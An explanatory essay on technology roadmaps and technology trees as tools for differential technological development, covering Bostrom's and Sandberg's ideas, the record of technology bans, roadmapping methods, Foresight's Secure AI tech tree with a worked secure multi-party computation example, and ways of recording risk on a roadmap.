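# Technology roadmaps as tools for steering development toward safer outcomes

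## What are technology roadmaps, technology trees and differential technological development?

A technology roadmap is a plan that links goals to the technologies needed to reach them, usually along a timeline. Companies, industries and government agencies have used roadmaps for decades to coordinate research and spending. Some researchers and funders who worry about dangerous technologies now also see roadmaps as a natural tool for differential technological development, the strategy of developing protective technologies before the hazards they protect against arrive.

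### Roadmaps and trees

A technology roadmap is usually a chart with time along the horizontal axis and several layers stacked above it. The top layer holds the purpose, such as a market to enter, a regulation to meet or a public need. Below it are the products or systems that would serve that purpose, and at the bottom are the technologies they require. For a carmaker that wants to sell a cheap electric van by 2032, the top layer might show the year in which large cities close their centres to diesel, the middle layer the van with its target price and range, and the bottom layer a battery below a certain cost, ready by 2029 to leave time for testing and tooling. Planners can read the chart downwards to see what the goal requires, and engineers can read it upwards to see what a better battery would be for.

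The makers of a roadmap set out what they want to happen and what it requires. People easily confuse this with a forecast, which is a prediction of what will probably happen. If the van never appears, a forecaster who predicted it was wrong, but the roadmap may still have been right about the battery if the company ran out of money. Roadmaps do contain forecasts, because every date on them depends on a guess about how fast the work can go, but those guesses are conditional. For example, the battery will arrive in 2029 if somebody pays for the research.

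A technology tree shows the order in which technologies depend on one another but, unlike a roadmap, gives no dates. The name comes from strategy games in which players choose what to research and each discovery opens up others. Francis Tresham's board game *Civilization* (1980) is usually credited with the first technology tree, and Sid Meier's 1991 computer game made the idea famous. Each node in the tree may represent a capability, an unsolved challenge or a proposed solution. An arrow from one node to another marks a dependency, meaning that the second needs the first. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, maps research fields this way.

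Mathematicians call such a structure a directed acyclic graph. It is directed because each arrow points one way, and acyclic because no route along the arrows leads back to its start. A loop would make a technology its own prerequisite, so nobody could ever develop it. "Tree" is a loose name, because each node in a true tree has at most one parent, whereas a technology commonly needs several others. Since there are no loops, there is always at least one order in which people could develop everything on the map with all prerequisites in place, and normally there are many. Where no chain of arrows joins two nodes, either can come first.

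Real dependencies are messier than those in a game, where the designer fixes the tree in advance and the player can see it. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives some simple examples, such as a telescope requiring clear glass and a telegraph requiring electricity. A computer requires switching components, but these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. A plain arrow can't show that any one of them is enough, which matters in practice because blocking one would not prevent someone from building a computer with another.

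### Differential technological development

Sandberg traces the wish to put defence ahead of attack to the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity might come to an early end.

Bostrom argued that a world of many independent states and limited surveillance is unlikely to enforce a complete ban on a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be terminal with a destructive machine that copies itself in the natural environment. In his view, people can still influence how fast particular technologies develop and perhaps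 in what sequence. He therefore defined differential technological development as an attempt to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up that of beneficial ones, particularly any that make other technologies less hazardous.

Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, a prominent worry at the time. He imagined an assembler, a device that could build a large range of objects to atomic precision from a design, some feedstock and a supply of energy. Some people could use assemblers to build destructive replicators, and others could use them to build defences. Bostrom wanted the defences in place before many independent powers could build the replicators. He chose the weapon's spread as the deadline, rather than its first appearance, because he thought a secret or a technology in many hands was extremely hard to contain. His strategy also included temporary delay from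 the start. If replicators turned out to be much easier to build than a defence, he wanted states to limit the uses of assemblers until reliable countermeasures existed, with force as the last resort against a state that refused.

Bostrom used the term "period of vulnerability" for the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the deployment of adequate protection against it. If the protection comes first, there is no such period. If the danger arrives in 2040 and the protection in 2046, the period lasts six years. Delaying the danger by two years and bringing the protection forward by four would eliminate it. Work that brings both dates forward equally would leave it at six years, which fits Bostrom's remark that developments of that kind are neutral for security, though he made an exception for work by countries one considers responsible.

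Bostrom restated the idea in 2019, and Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes both versions. In the later version, Bostrom calls for retarding the development of harmful technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce "the existential risks posed by nature or by other technologies". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom also changed "implementation" to "development". A government can slow the implementation of a technology that engineers already know how to build, but to slow its development, the government has to intervene during research, when people know less about what the technology will do.

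### Four categories of technology

Both of Bostrom's definitions sort technologies into dangerous and beneficial, as though each could be judged alone. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus to how technologies affect one another. Its principle is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing", a wording that Sandberg, a co-author, repeats in his chapter.

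They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds of risk-reducing technologies: safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Risk-increasing technologies make some harm more likely or more severe. An example is research that makes a dangerous pathogen more transmissible. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. For example, permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began to fit to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make unauthorised use harder. Defensive technologies protect against the risky technology without changing it, as a vaccine protects against a pathogen. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

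The categories overlap slightly. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car alone, though building an airbag into a steering wheel arguably modifies the car. The choice of label matters little, but Nielsen raises a deeper doubt about whether people can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk at all.

Timing matters within a single project too. The American military resented the permissive action links and for many years was very slow to install them. Someone may even have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety technologies are often ineffective when engineers add them late.

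Sandbrink and colleagues first cite clean energy as evidence that people can deliberately manage the relative timing of technologies. Governments and firms supported solar power as a substitute long before it could compete on price. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped; at that rate, ten doublings leave roughly a tenth of the original price. This is good evidence that sustained investment can bring a substitute forward, but poor evidence that a protective technology can arrive before the harmful one, because fossil fuels already powered the world economy when the effort began. The first version of the working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), makes the more modest claim that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

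The researchers have also come to claim less for the idea. In 2022 they proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation, the field that studies how to steer research toward socially acceptable ends. In a later revision they described it as one way to generate policy options, which people should then weigh more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, gave the idea that new name and kept the four categories.

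### The completion conjecture and the record of bans

A permanent ban on the worst technologies would make their order of arrival irrelevant. Many who prefer to influence that order doubt that any ban can be permanent. The strongest form of this doubt is the technology completion conjecture. Bostrom's 2009 version, quoted by Sandberg, holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a looser version that extends this to all capabilities the laws of physics allow.

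Taken literally, the looser version is false. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks this objection is uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain a significant capability once somebody wanted it. He gives Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991, as an example of a long delay between idea and construction. Examples like this cannot establish the conjecture, because Sandberg chose them from ideas that were eventually realised. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because it sets no deadline and a device that does not exist today could still be built later.

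A better reason to take it seriously is that many people might act. When one actor is enough to produce a global consequence, and each actor judges independently, the decision in effect falls to whoever is most optimistic. Sandberg, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *n* independent laboratories has a probability *p* of going ahead with a technology that would be better left alone, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, this probability is about 10 per cent for ten laboratories, 63 per cent for a hundred and 95 per cent for three hundred. Laboratories can lower it by sharing information or coordinating. The same arithmetic also makes it more likely that a useful defensive technology will be developed, because only one funder has to pay for it, even if most mistakenly turn it down.

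If the conjecture is right, banning a technology only delays it, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. The order in which technologies arrive could still change, even if the final list is fixed. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

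The history of bans gives the conjecture some support. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. On his reading, bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides on and enforces the ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to obtain it are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers have a stake.

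Preventing human reproductive cloning was an easy success, since hardly anyone wanted it. The 1995 United Nations protocol against blinding laser weapons is more impressive because states agreed to it before any army had used such weapons in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross knew of no comparable case since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while their production and use stayed widespread. Researchers work in the open and obey the law, so a ban can stop the people most likely to discover how to make a technology safer while others continue working on it.

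Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't keep out a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any direct prohibition, by making them too expensive to develop. If he is right, commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, and a dangerous technology may be easier to hold back than Bostrom supposed. The two disagree about how long an imperfect ban can delay a technology, but the case for changing the order in which technologies are developed holds either way, because delaying the dangerous one is half of that strategy.

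If attack remains easier than defence even when both technologies are mature, developing the defence first gives only temporary protection, however good the timing.

### Why changing the order requires a map

Anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies are developed has to know which orders are possible. People can sometimes identify what a technology will require long before it can be built. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight, nearly two centuries before anyone had one. A technology tree records many such observations and shows how they fit together.

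Whether funders can get a protective technology developed before a dangerous one depends on how the two are connected in the technology tree. If the dangerous technology depends on the protective one, the protection will come first whatever anybody does. If neither depends on the other, even indirectly, funders have a real chance to decide which comes first. If engineers cannot build or test a defence until they have the thing it defends against, funding can shorten the period of vulnerability but cannot remove it, and the remaining hope is to slow the spread of the dangerous technology. If both technologies need the same earlier step, funding that step to hasten the protection also hastens the danger.

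## How is a map toward a chosen technology drawn?

Mapmakers usually work backward from a chosen technology that nobody can build yet. They list what it would require, then what each requirement would itself require, until they reach things that people can already do. They then look for the missing pieces that everything else depends on, estimate how long the work will take, show the map to people who know the field, and correct it as the field advances.

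American companies in fields such as aerospace, energy and semiconductors began making roadmaps in the 1960s. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing have since developed a general method that they teach to companies and charities. *An Introductory Guide to Strategic and Technology Roadmaps*, by Rob Phaal, divides the method into seven steps: clarifying what the roadmap is for, designing its layers and timeframe, deciding whom to involve, designing the process, carrying it out, validating and using the result, and learning from the exercise.

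Adam Marblestone's *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (2025) describes a looser version for scientists. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up independent teams to build research tools that are too big for a university laboratory to take on. Companies planning a new product usually know that it can be built, but the scientists Marblestone writes for often don't know whether physics permits what they want, so they spend more of their effort finding out exactly what makes it hard. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* treats scientific roadmapping as another name for exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and plausible engineering route to a future technology.

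### Fixing the goal

Phaal wants a small steering group to settle what the roadmap is for before drawing begins. The group includes the "customer" who will own the result, and it decides which needs the roadmap should serve, how much time and money the exercise can take, and what to assume. The group then chooses the layers of the chart and the number of years it covers. The finished chart should show why, what, how, when, who and where. None of the seven steps in Phaal's process involves considering what harm the technology could do.

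The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a British sea-rescue charity, used the Cambridge method to plan for drones. It asked how they could improve searches, monitor high-risk areas and deliver survival equipment, and it set out a plan for the short, medium and long term. This goal covers many kinds of technology but is specific enough for workshop participants to tell what belongs on the chart.

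Marblestone looks for goals that researchers agree would transform a field but whose feasibility they dispute. He also wants the goal to be precise, because a group that simply wants to work on Alzheimer's disease has no way to decide what to leave out. If the group instead wants to map every connection between the neurons in a mouse's brain for a large but reasonable sum, it can calculate how far present methods fall short.

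### Working backward to the bottleneck

More than a decade ago, Marblestone helped write a roadmap toward measuring the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain at once, every millisecond, without damaging the brain. *Roadmapping research*, Effective Thesis' guide for students, uses that work as its model.

The mapmakers first list every method that anyone uses or has proposed, such as magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound. Then they decide how to score each one. They score magnetic resonance imaging, for example, mainly on how small a region it can pick out and how quickly. Next they ask what the laws of physics allow. Sound can only travel through the brain so fast, and implants can only push aside so much tissue before they do serious damage. If a method performs far below its physical limit, they ask what is holding it back and how to get around it.

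Rough arithmetic helps at this stage. A mouse's brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so reading each one every millisecond produces about 70 billion readings a second. Whatever sensors a team chooses, the team will have to carry that much information out of the skull or compress it.

A bottleneck is a missing capability that holds up many others. Unlike a physical limit, it may be overcome with money or ingenuity. Marblestone gives an example from biology, where medical innovation was being held back because researchers could not measure the proteins in single cells. In 2018 Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov proposed specific ways to improve the measurements' sensitivity and speed by orders of magnitude, and an institute devoted to the problem followed.

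Sometimes researchers can avoid the obstacle. While other microscopists tried to zoom in further on a biological sample, the inventors of expansion microscopy made the sample swell evenly so that an ordinary microscope could show the detail. Effective Thesis recommends looking for such workarounds by imagining the opposite of what everyone else is doing, or by searching other sciences and nature for an existing solution.

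The map also has to show where the field stands now. Marblestone calls this a landscape analysis, a survey of who is working on what and under which assumptions. It covers people and approaches as well as published results, so it can show what nobody is trying. AI tools have made the reading much easier, though Marblestone thinks candid conversations with the people doing the work are still the best source.

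Researchers can break a goal into requirements only if they have some idea of how the technology will work. Marblestone says it would have been hard to draw a roadmap to human-level play at Go or Atari games, because researchers had no idea what qualities a solution needed. He adds that there is not yet a physics of intelligence as there is of electromagnetism. A map toward a brain scanner can therefore rely more on calculation than a map toward trustworthy AI can.

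### "All of" and "any of" dependencies

Marblestone suggests breaking a goal into necessary or sufficient conditions. On a technology tree, this leads to two kinds of dependency. A node may need all of its prerequisites, as an electric telegraph needs both a source of current and a wire to carry it. Or it may need only one of several alternatives, as a computer can be built with any of three kinds of switch.

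A reader who takes every arrow as a requirement will put the bottleneck in the wrong place. Suppose the first computer needs a memory and switches, and the switches can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. The memory will be ready in eight years. Relays are ready now, vacuum tubes will be ready in three years and transistors in fifteen. The computer can arrive in eight years using relays, and only faster work on the memory will bring it forward. But if the map shows four plain arrows running into the computer, a reader will think it must wait fifteen years for the transistor. A funder in a hurry will then pay for transistor research, which would improve later computers but not bring the first one forward. Engineers built working computers with relays and with vacuum tubes before anyone had invented the transistor.

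A node that needs all of its prerequisites has to wait for the latest of them, while a node that needs any one of them waits only for the earliest. If we ignore the time it takes to put the parts together, the computer arrives after

max(8, min(0, 3, 15)) = 8 years.

A map that doesn't show whether a technology needs all of several projects or only one of them also distorts estimates of its chance of success. Suppose three projects each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success. If the technology needs all three, its chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If any one is enough, its chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66 per cent.

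The essay *Technology Forecasting* blames this confusion for much misplaced pessimism about technology. A critic finds one step that probably won't work and concludes that the technology will never be built, even though engineers need only one route that works. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of producing its nuclear material in parallel for this reason. The argument is good, but alternatives are rarely as independent as the calculation requires. If all three projects rely on the same untested theory, they will probably fail together, and 66 per cent will be far too high.

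Some steps remain bottlenecks even when people look hard for alternatives. The essay compares two ways to create a human genome to a chosen design. One is iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations, selecting as they go. Probably only one procedure for those conversions is effective, so if it fails, the whole approach fails. The other is to synthesise the genome from scratch, for which chemists have several ways to join the building blocks of DNA. The essay therefore considers synthesis more likely to arrive first, despite embryo selection's considerable head start.

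Mapmakers can show the distinction by adding a node for the function. In the computer example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors would all lead to a node called "switch", with the label "any of". The switch and the memory would then lead to the computer, with the label "all of". Readers can then see that there are three ways to get a switch and, so far, only one way to get a memory.

The map still depends on what its makers can think of. If they list only one kind of memory because none of them has heard of another, they will draw a bottleneck that does not exist. Marblestone asks them to explore every possible route, including those far from anything people are trying now. Nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete, so a bottleneck on a map is best treated as a claim that its makers knew no way around it.

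### Dates, readiness levels and review

An industrial roadmap needs dates because a company has to decide when to hire people and build factories. Scientists often can't honestly give a date, but they can record how mature each technology is. The usual scale is the technology readiness level, which NASA introduced in the 1970s and which now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles, and at level 3, they have shown by experiment that the idea can work. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a realistic environment, and at level 9, the complete system has worked in actual use.

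A readiness level shows how far a technology has come but not how long the rest will take. Moving from level 3 to level 4 might take one year or thirty. Averaging the levels of several components is also misleading. A machine that needs three components at levels 9, 9 and 2 has an average of almost 7, but it is only as ready as the component at level 2. If the three components were alternatives, the machine would be as ready as the best one.

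Ratings also go out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Tech Maturity Index* (2026) rates the components of emerging technologies on a coarser scale, from early experiments to commodities. As of January 2026, it showed 12 new components and 36 rating changes.

Most dates and ratings come from expert judgement, which mapmakers commonly gather in workshops. The Institute for Manufacturing (2020) describes a format in which participants first put their views on a large wall chart covering the whole topic, then pick out particular opportunities and concerns to explore in small groups. Phaal recommends that beginners hold a one- or two-day workshop using paper or ordinary office software, because expensive software can distract people from talking to each other. Marblestone wants the group to include experts frustrated by barriers in their field and newcomers who don't yet share its assumptions.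 One person should then combine their contributions and question them.

Phaal judges a roadmap by whether it gives an organisation confidence and consensus about what to do next. Marblestone says consensus is not the goal, and that group discussion may uncover paths that no single participant could fully describe or even believe in. The difference makes sense because Phaal is advising companies, which have to settle on a plan, while Marblestone is advising scientists with an unsolved problem, who may miss the answer if they drop an unlikely route too soon.

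Consensus can also be a problem for companies. According to *Roadmapping as process*, Motorola's original 1987 method required a "minority report" alongside any roadmap a group produced by consensus. This safeguard takes little effort and would be useful on a map for differential technological development, where a shared mistake about what a defence requires could misdirect years of funding.

After the review, the roadmap's makers have to keep it current. Phaal says roadmaps for software and electronics need more frequent updates than those for materials or infrastructure, and that new regulations or a competitor's actions may require an extra update. He suggests sometimes starting again from a blank sheet to test old assumptions. He also says a roadmap should not be judged by its accuracy as a forecast. That is reasonable for a company that changes its plans as it learns, but it makes roadmaps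 hard to evaluate, because a plan is never clearly wrong if its makers keep revising it.

### Foresight's technology trees

The Foresight Institute began its technology trees in 2022, with one each for nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space, longevity and cryptography. It built them from interviews with experts. The experts it lists include people from the satellite company Planet Labs, Stanford University, the University of Manchester and Convergent Research.

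Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president, said in a talk that year that the maps would give newcomers an overview of a field and show funders projects they could speed up. Reports can do the same but are tedious to read, so she wanted something like a graphical Wikipedia that showed how ideas relate.

Readers can trace possible paths through the trees. In the space tree, one path toward terraforming, or making another planet habitable, goes through giant mirrors that control the planet's temperature, and another goes through powerful greenhouse gases made from carbon and fluorine. Anyone serious about terraforming would want to know whether a planet needs both or whether either alone would be enough.

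The cryptography tree, also called "intelligent cooperation", was among the topics at Foresight Institute's *2024 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2024). In mid-2025 the Foresight Institute (2025) announced a new tree for secure AI, the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree. "Multipolar" refers to a world in which many actors have powerful AI systems and no single system or organisation dominates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, funded the final version. Martin Karlsson supplied the software platform, Coordination Network, and the AI researcher Linda Petrini built the tree. In *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*, Petrini presented the method and the community input that had shaped it.

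The tree has five goals:

- an ecosystem in which AI systems cooperate safely with people and with one another
- joint work on AI that keeps each party's data private
- AI that is robust and hard to attack
- AI that outsiders can inspect and check
- agents that are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend

Each goal branches into capabilities (black nodes), then the challenges that block progress (orange nodes), then possible solutions (green nodes). One challenge, for example, is that groups of learning agents can become selfish or keep changing their behaviour instead of settling into stable cooperation. The tree also shows which laboratories, companies and projects are working on each piece, and a chatbot can guide the reader through a branch or look for relevant papers.

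This layout follows the order in which a newcomer might ask questions. A reader who wants to use the tree as a plan has to read it in reverse, because researchers must find a solution before they can overcome the challenge, gain the capability and reach the goal.

### The privacy branch, from goal to solution

The goal of the privacy branch is to let people work together on AI without sharing their private data. For instance, hospitals might want to train a diagnostic model on all their patients' records even where the law forbids them to share those records. The capabilities on this branch include secure multi-party computation and federated learning.

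Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of patients with a rare disease, but none will reveal its own number. They agree to use only the last three digits of any sum, so that 1,445 becomes 445. Each hospital splits its number into three pieces, choosing two at random and picking the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other hospitals.

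| Hospital | Patients | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 417 | 308 | 395 |
| B | 85 | 602 | 911 | 572 |
| C | 240 | 133 | 526 | 581 |
| Last three digits of the sum | 445 | 152 | 745 | 548 |

Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 152, 745 and 548, add up to 1,445, which gives the correct total of 445. A single piece is just a random number, so the hospital that receives it learns nothing about the sender's patients.

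The main challenge is the amount of communication and computation required. The hospitals can add such pieces together easily, but to multiply two hidden numbers they have to exchange more messages, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications. *Scaling Trust*, a programme document from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes general-purpose computation on private data as "not practical yet for many applications", though it is improving quickly. Researchers could find more efficient cryptography, engineers could build faster chips for it, or the hospitals could use secure hardware that protects the computation from outsiders. For some uses, any one of these might be enough.

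In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who averages them. The records never leave the hospital, but the changes can still reveal something about the patients. To prevent this, the hospitals can add up the changes with secure multi-party computation, so that the coordinator sees only the total. They need both techniques here because neither protects patients' data fully on its own.

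The combination also makes it harder to notice when a participant sends false changes to sabotage the model, because the coordinator can't see individual changes. The hospitals need a way to check contributions without seeing them, which belongs to the branches on security and verification. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* similarly argues that privacy often has to be balanced with verification if recipients are to rely on the information they get.

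In *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Andrew Trask argues that almost every solution on the tree depends on combinations of this kind. Trask founded OpenMined, a non-profit that appears on the tree. He calls the tree one of the clearest and most complete classifications of the parts of secure AI, but he says it leaves the combinations unresolved. The tree shows that pairs of techniques could help each other, but not what a complete system would look like. A funder could therefore pay for every part and still have nothing that worked. Trask thinks the last major obstacle may be the question of who would have an incentive to put the parts together.

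### Choices that mapmakers cannot avoid

Somebody has to choose the goal of a map, and Foresight took a side in a dispute when it chose secure multipolar AI. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for a world of many AI systems but acknowledges that some people think a single dominant system would be safer. With many systems, more people could get help making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, somebody might keep attempting a takeover, and the parties could fail to cooperate even when all of them would benefit. People who give more weight to those dangers would want a different map. Even a perfect map of cooperative AI would not settle what to do about a developer who ignored it.

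The choice of goal is easier to check when the people who pay for a map also use it. *Agile Roadmapping* notes that companies often use the roadmaps they pay for, whereas governments often commission them for a range of public bodies, each with its own purposes. Foresight's trees are closer to the government case, since they are meant for any researcher, funder or policymaker who finds them useful. A funder should therefore check whether it shares the map's goal.

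Mapmakers also have to decide how detailed the nodes should be. "Better batteries" is too broad for a funder to know what to pay for, but a separate node for every electrode material would make the important ones hard to find. Duettmann called this a balancing act, and Phaal warns that too much detail makes a roadmap less useful and harder to maintain. *The Universal Tech Tree*, in Asterisk, describes a tree of past inventions whose creator generally gives a technology its own node if it has its own Wikipedia page and allows people to do something new. His tree has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. He says that many connections are still missing, even though he can consult a historical record, which people mapping future technologies can't do.

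A technology's date on the map also depends on which version is counted. The light-emitting diode could date from 1927, when Oleg Losev made a working version, from 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or from 1968, when Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays. The historical tree normally uses the first practical version. For differential technological development, the choice of date could determine whether a map shows a period of vulnerability at all, because a defence that works once in a laboratory may not protect anyone until forty years later.

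Finally, somebody has to keep the map up to date. It is unclear whether anyone still updates Foresight's five older trees. Their page shows no revision dates, and it still lists one expert as a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. That is weak evidence of neglect, because Foresight may have kept the titles people held when they contributed. The AI tree may have stopped changing too. Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees cn.v2* marks the project "completed", although Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* page still linked to the launch recording in 2026. Phaal's rule is that fast-moving fields need frequent updates, so the AI tree is the one that most needs updating from its 2025 version.

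## Can each step on the map record its risks and mitigations?

A mapmaker can attach a note about risk to any step, but how much the note helps steer technology toward safety depends on the kind of risk it describes. Plan risk is the chance that a roadmap's users will miss its goals because of delay, cost or technical failure. Technology risk is the harm that a technology could cause once it exists, through accidents, misuse or side effects. A mitigation is a technical or institutional measure that lowers a stated technology risk. Most published work on risk in roadmapping deals with plan risk, so anyone who wants to record technology risks and mitigations for each step has to adapt methods designed for plan risk.

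### Plan risk and technology risk

The carmaker's electric van faces both kinds of risk. The battery might be ready in 2031 instead of 2029, which is a plan risk. It might also catch fire in an underground car park, which is a technology risk. A fire could delay the van too, because the company would have to redesign the battery. But a company that tracks only plan risk will count only what the fire costs the company, and will leave out harm to the people who live above the car park unless they sue.

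With a dangerous technology, plan risk and technology risk can move in opposite directions. If a laboratory wants to make a pathogen more transmissible, a higher chance that the experiment will work lowers the plan risk but raises the technology risk. With a protective technology, plan risk is itself a safety problem, because a vaccine that arrives two years late leaves people vulnerable for two more years. A map for differential technological development therefore needs good estimates of plan risk for its protective nodes. It also needs estimates of technology risk for every node, including the protective ones, since vaccines can have side effects.

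The literature does not clearly separate the risk that a technology will fail from the risk that it will cause harm. *Research on technology prospect risk of high-tech projects based on patent analysis* proposes a way for governments to decide which projects to fund, and uses high "technology risk" to mean doubtful prospects. In *Scenarios and roadmapping*, Ringland, Ilevbare and colleagues describe a one-day workshop that the Institute for Manufacturing ran for the oil company BP on the future of transport in Europe. Sixteen outside experts worked through several possible futures up to 2040, so that BP could watch for signs that its assumptions were going wrong. The organisers wanted someone to bring a "risk" perspective, but their stated objectives were to learn how transport might develop, what would drive the change and which new technologies mattered most, and did not include finding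 out what harm those technologies might do.

The best evidence on how roadmaps treat risk comes from Ilevbare's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into the Treatment of Uncertainty and Risk in Roadmapping* (2013), which defines risk as a loss of value to the firm that comes with uncertainty. Ilevbare searched 650 public roadmaps from 1994 to 2010 for "risk", "uncertain" and related words. He found them in 85 roadmaps, 64 of which used them about the roadmap's own strategy. Of the 650, 22 (3.4 per cent) took steps to deal with the risks or uncertainties they acknowledged, half of them by planning for several scenarios. Ilevbare also examined 369 roadmap charts picked at random. Risk or uncertainty appeared on 14, and 10 of those also showed how severe a risk was or what the planners would do about it.

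These figures are good evidence that roadmaps rarely deal with plan risk, but weaker evidence about technology risk. This is because Ilevbare excluded documents that mentioned risk in ways unrelated to the roadmap's strategy, and a search of this kind could miss a roadmap that used only terms like "hazards" or "safety".

Even the charts that did show risk mostly showed how uncertain their makers were. One AI roadmap colored its milestones green, yellow or red by how uncertain they were, and blue if they were wishful thinking or science fiction. Idaho National Laboratory's 2009 roadmap for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant used technology readiness levels to describe each technology's risk. By that measure, a reactor component becomes less risky as it gets closer to working, regardless of what it could release in an accident.

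### Adding risk to the workshop

To find out why groups of planners overlook risk, Ilevbare interviewed 11 experienced practitioners and studied five recent roadmapping exercises in Canada, the United States, Finland and Britain. He found that participants tend to avoid uncertainty they can't resolve and to overestimate how well they could manage problems. They also go along with the group, and the search for consensus in roadmapping probably increases this conformity.

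His answer was "risk-aware roadmapping", which adds several steps to the Institute for Manufacturing's one-day strategy workshop. He first designed it like this:

1. Before the workshop, participants send in their views on market trends and rate their confidence in each one. If they have little confidence about a trend that matters a great deal, the facilitator prepares two scenarios, and the workshop splits into two groups that each build a chart for one of them.
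2. At the workshop, participants put trends, possible products and technologies on a wall chart. They vote for the most important ones in a way that makes it harder to copy each other.
3. A devil's advocate challenges the assumptions behind the leading ideas with "what if" questions. The group writes down each doubtful assumption and links it to the ideas it could undermine.
4. Small groups take one idea each and list its market risks and technical risks, helped by prompts printed on the chart.
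5. The groups rate each risk on a probability-impact matrix and propose a response to the worst ones. They can avoid a risk, remove its source, make it less likely, reduce its effect, share it with someone else or accept it.
6. Everyone meets again to compare the ideas by their risks and expected rewards.

A probability-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and the size of the effect along the other. Suppose the carmaker scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A supplier delay that is likely (4) but would have a modest effect (2) scores 8. A battery design failure that is unlikely (2) but would end the project (5) scores 10, so the group discusses the battery first. Ilevbare used a simpler exercise in which participants placed risks by judgement.

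This is good enough for plan risk, because there is a limit to what a company can lose on a project. The harm from a technology can be far larger, and a five-point scale hides the difference. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 deaths on average, while an even chance of ten deaths amounts to five. On the carmaker's scale, the first risk might score 1 × 5 = 5 and the second 4 × 2 = 8, so the group would start with the smaller risk. Mapmakers who use the matrix for technology risk should write the estimated numbers beside the scores, or at least list possible catastrophes separately.

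The practitioners agreed that roadmaps should deal with risk, but some worried that the extra analysis would make the workshop too complicated. One thought people could manage two or three pieces of analysis but that ten would probably overwhelm them. Another did not want risk to crowd out discussion of where the organisation was going. Several of Ilevbare's additions conflict with ordinary practice. For example, facilitators are supposed to stay neutral, but a facilitator who brings up risks the group would rather ignore has to join the argument.

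Ilevbare presented the design to a focus group of strategic planners and to practitioners who knew the original workshop. He then revised it, replacing a chart that inferred a technology's risk from its readiness level with a separate step for profiling risks, and tried the revised version inside companies. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *De-risking projects early* (2013), the companies came from several sectors, and outside consultants also applied the method to test whether it was coherent and usable.

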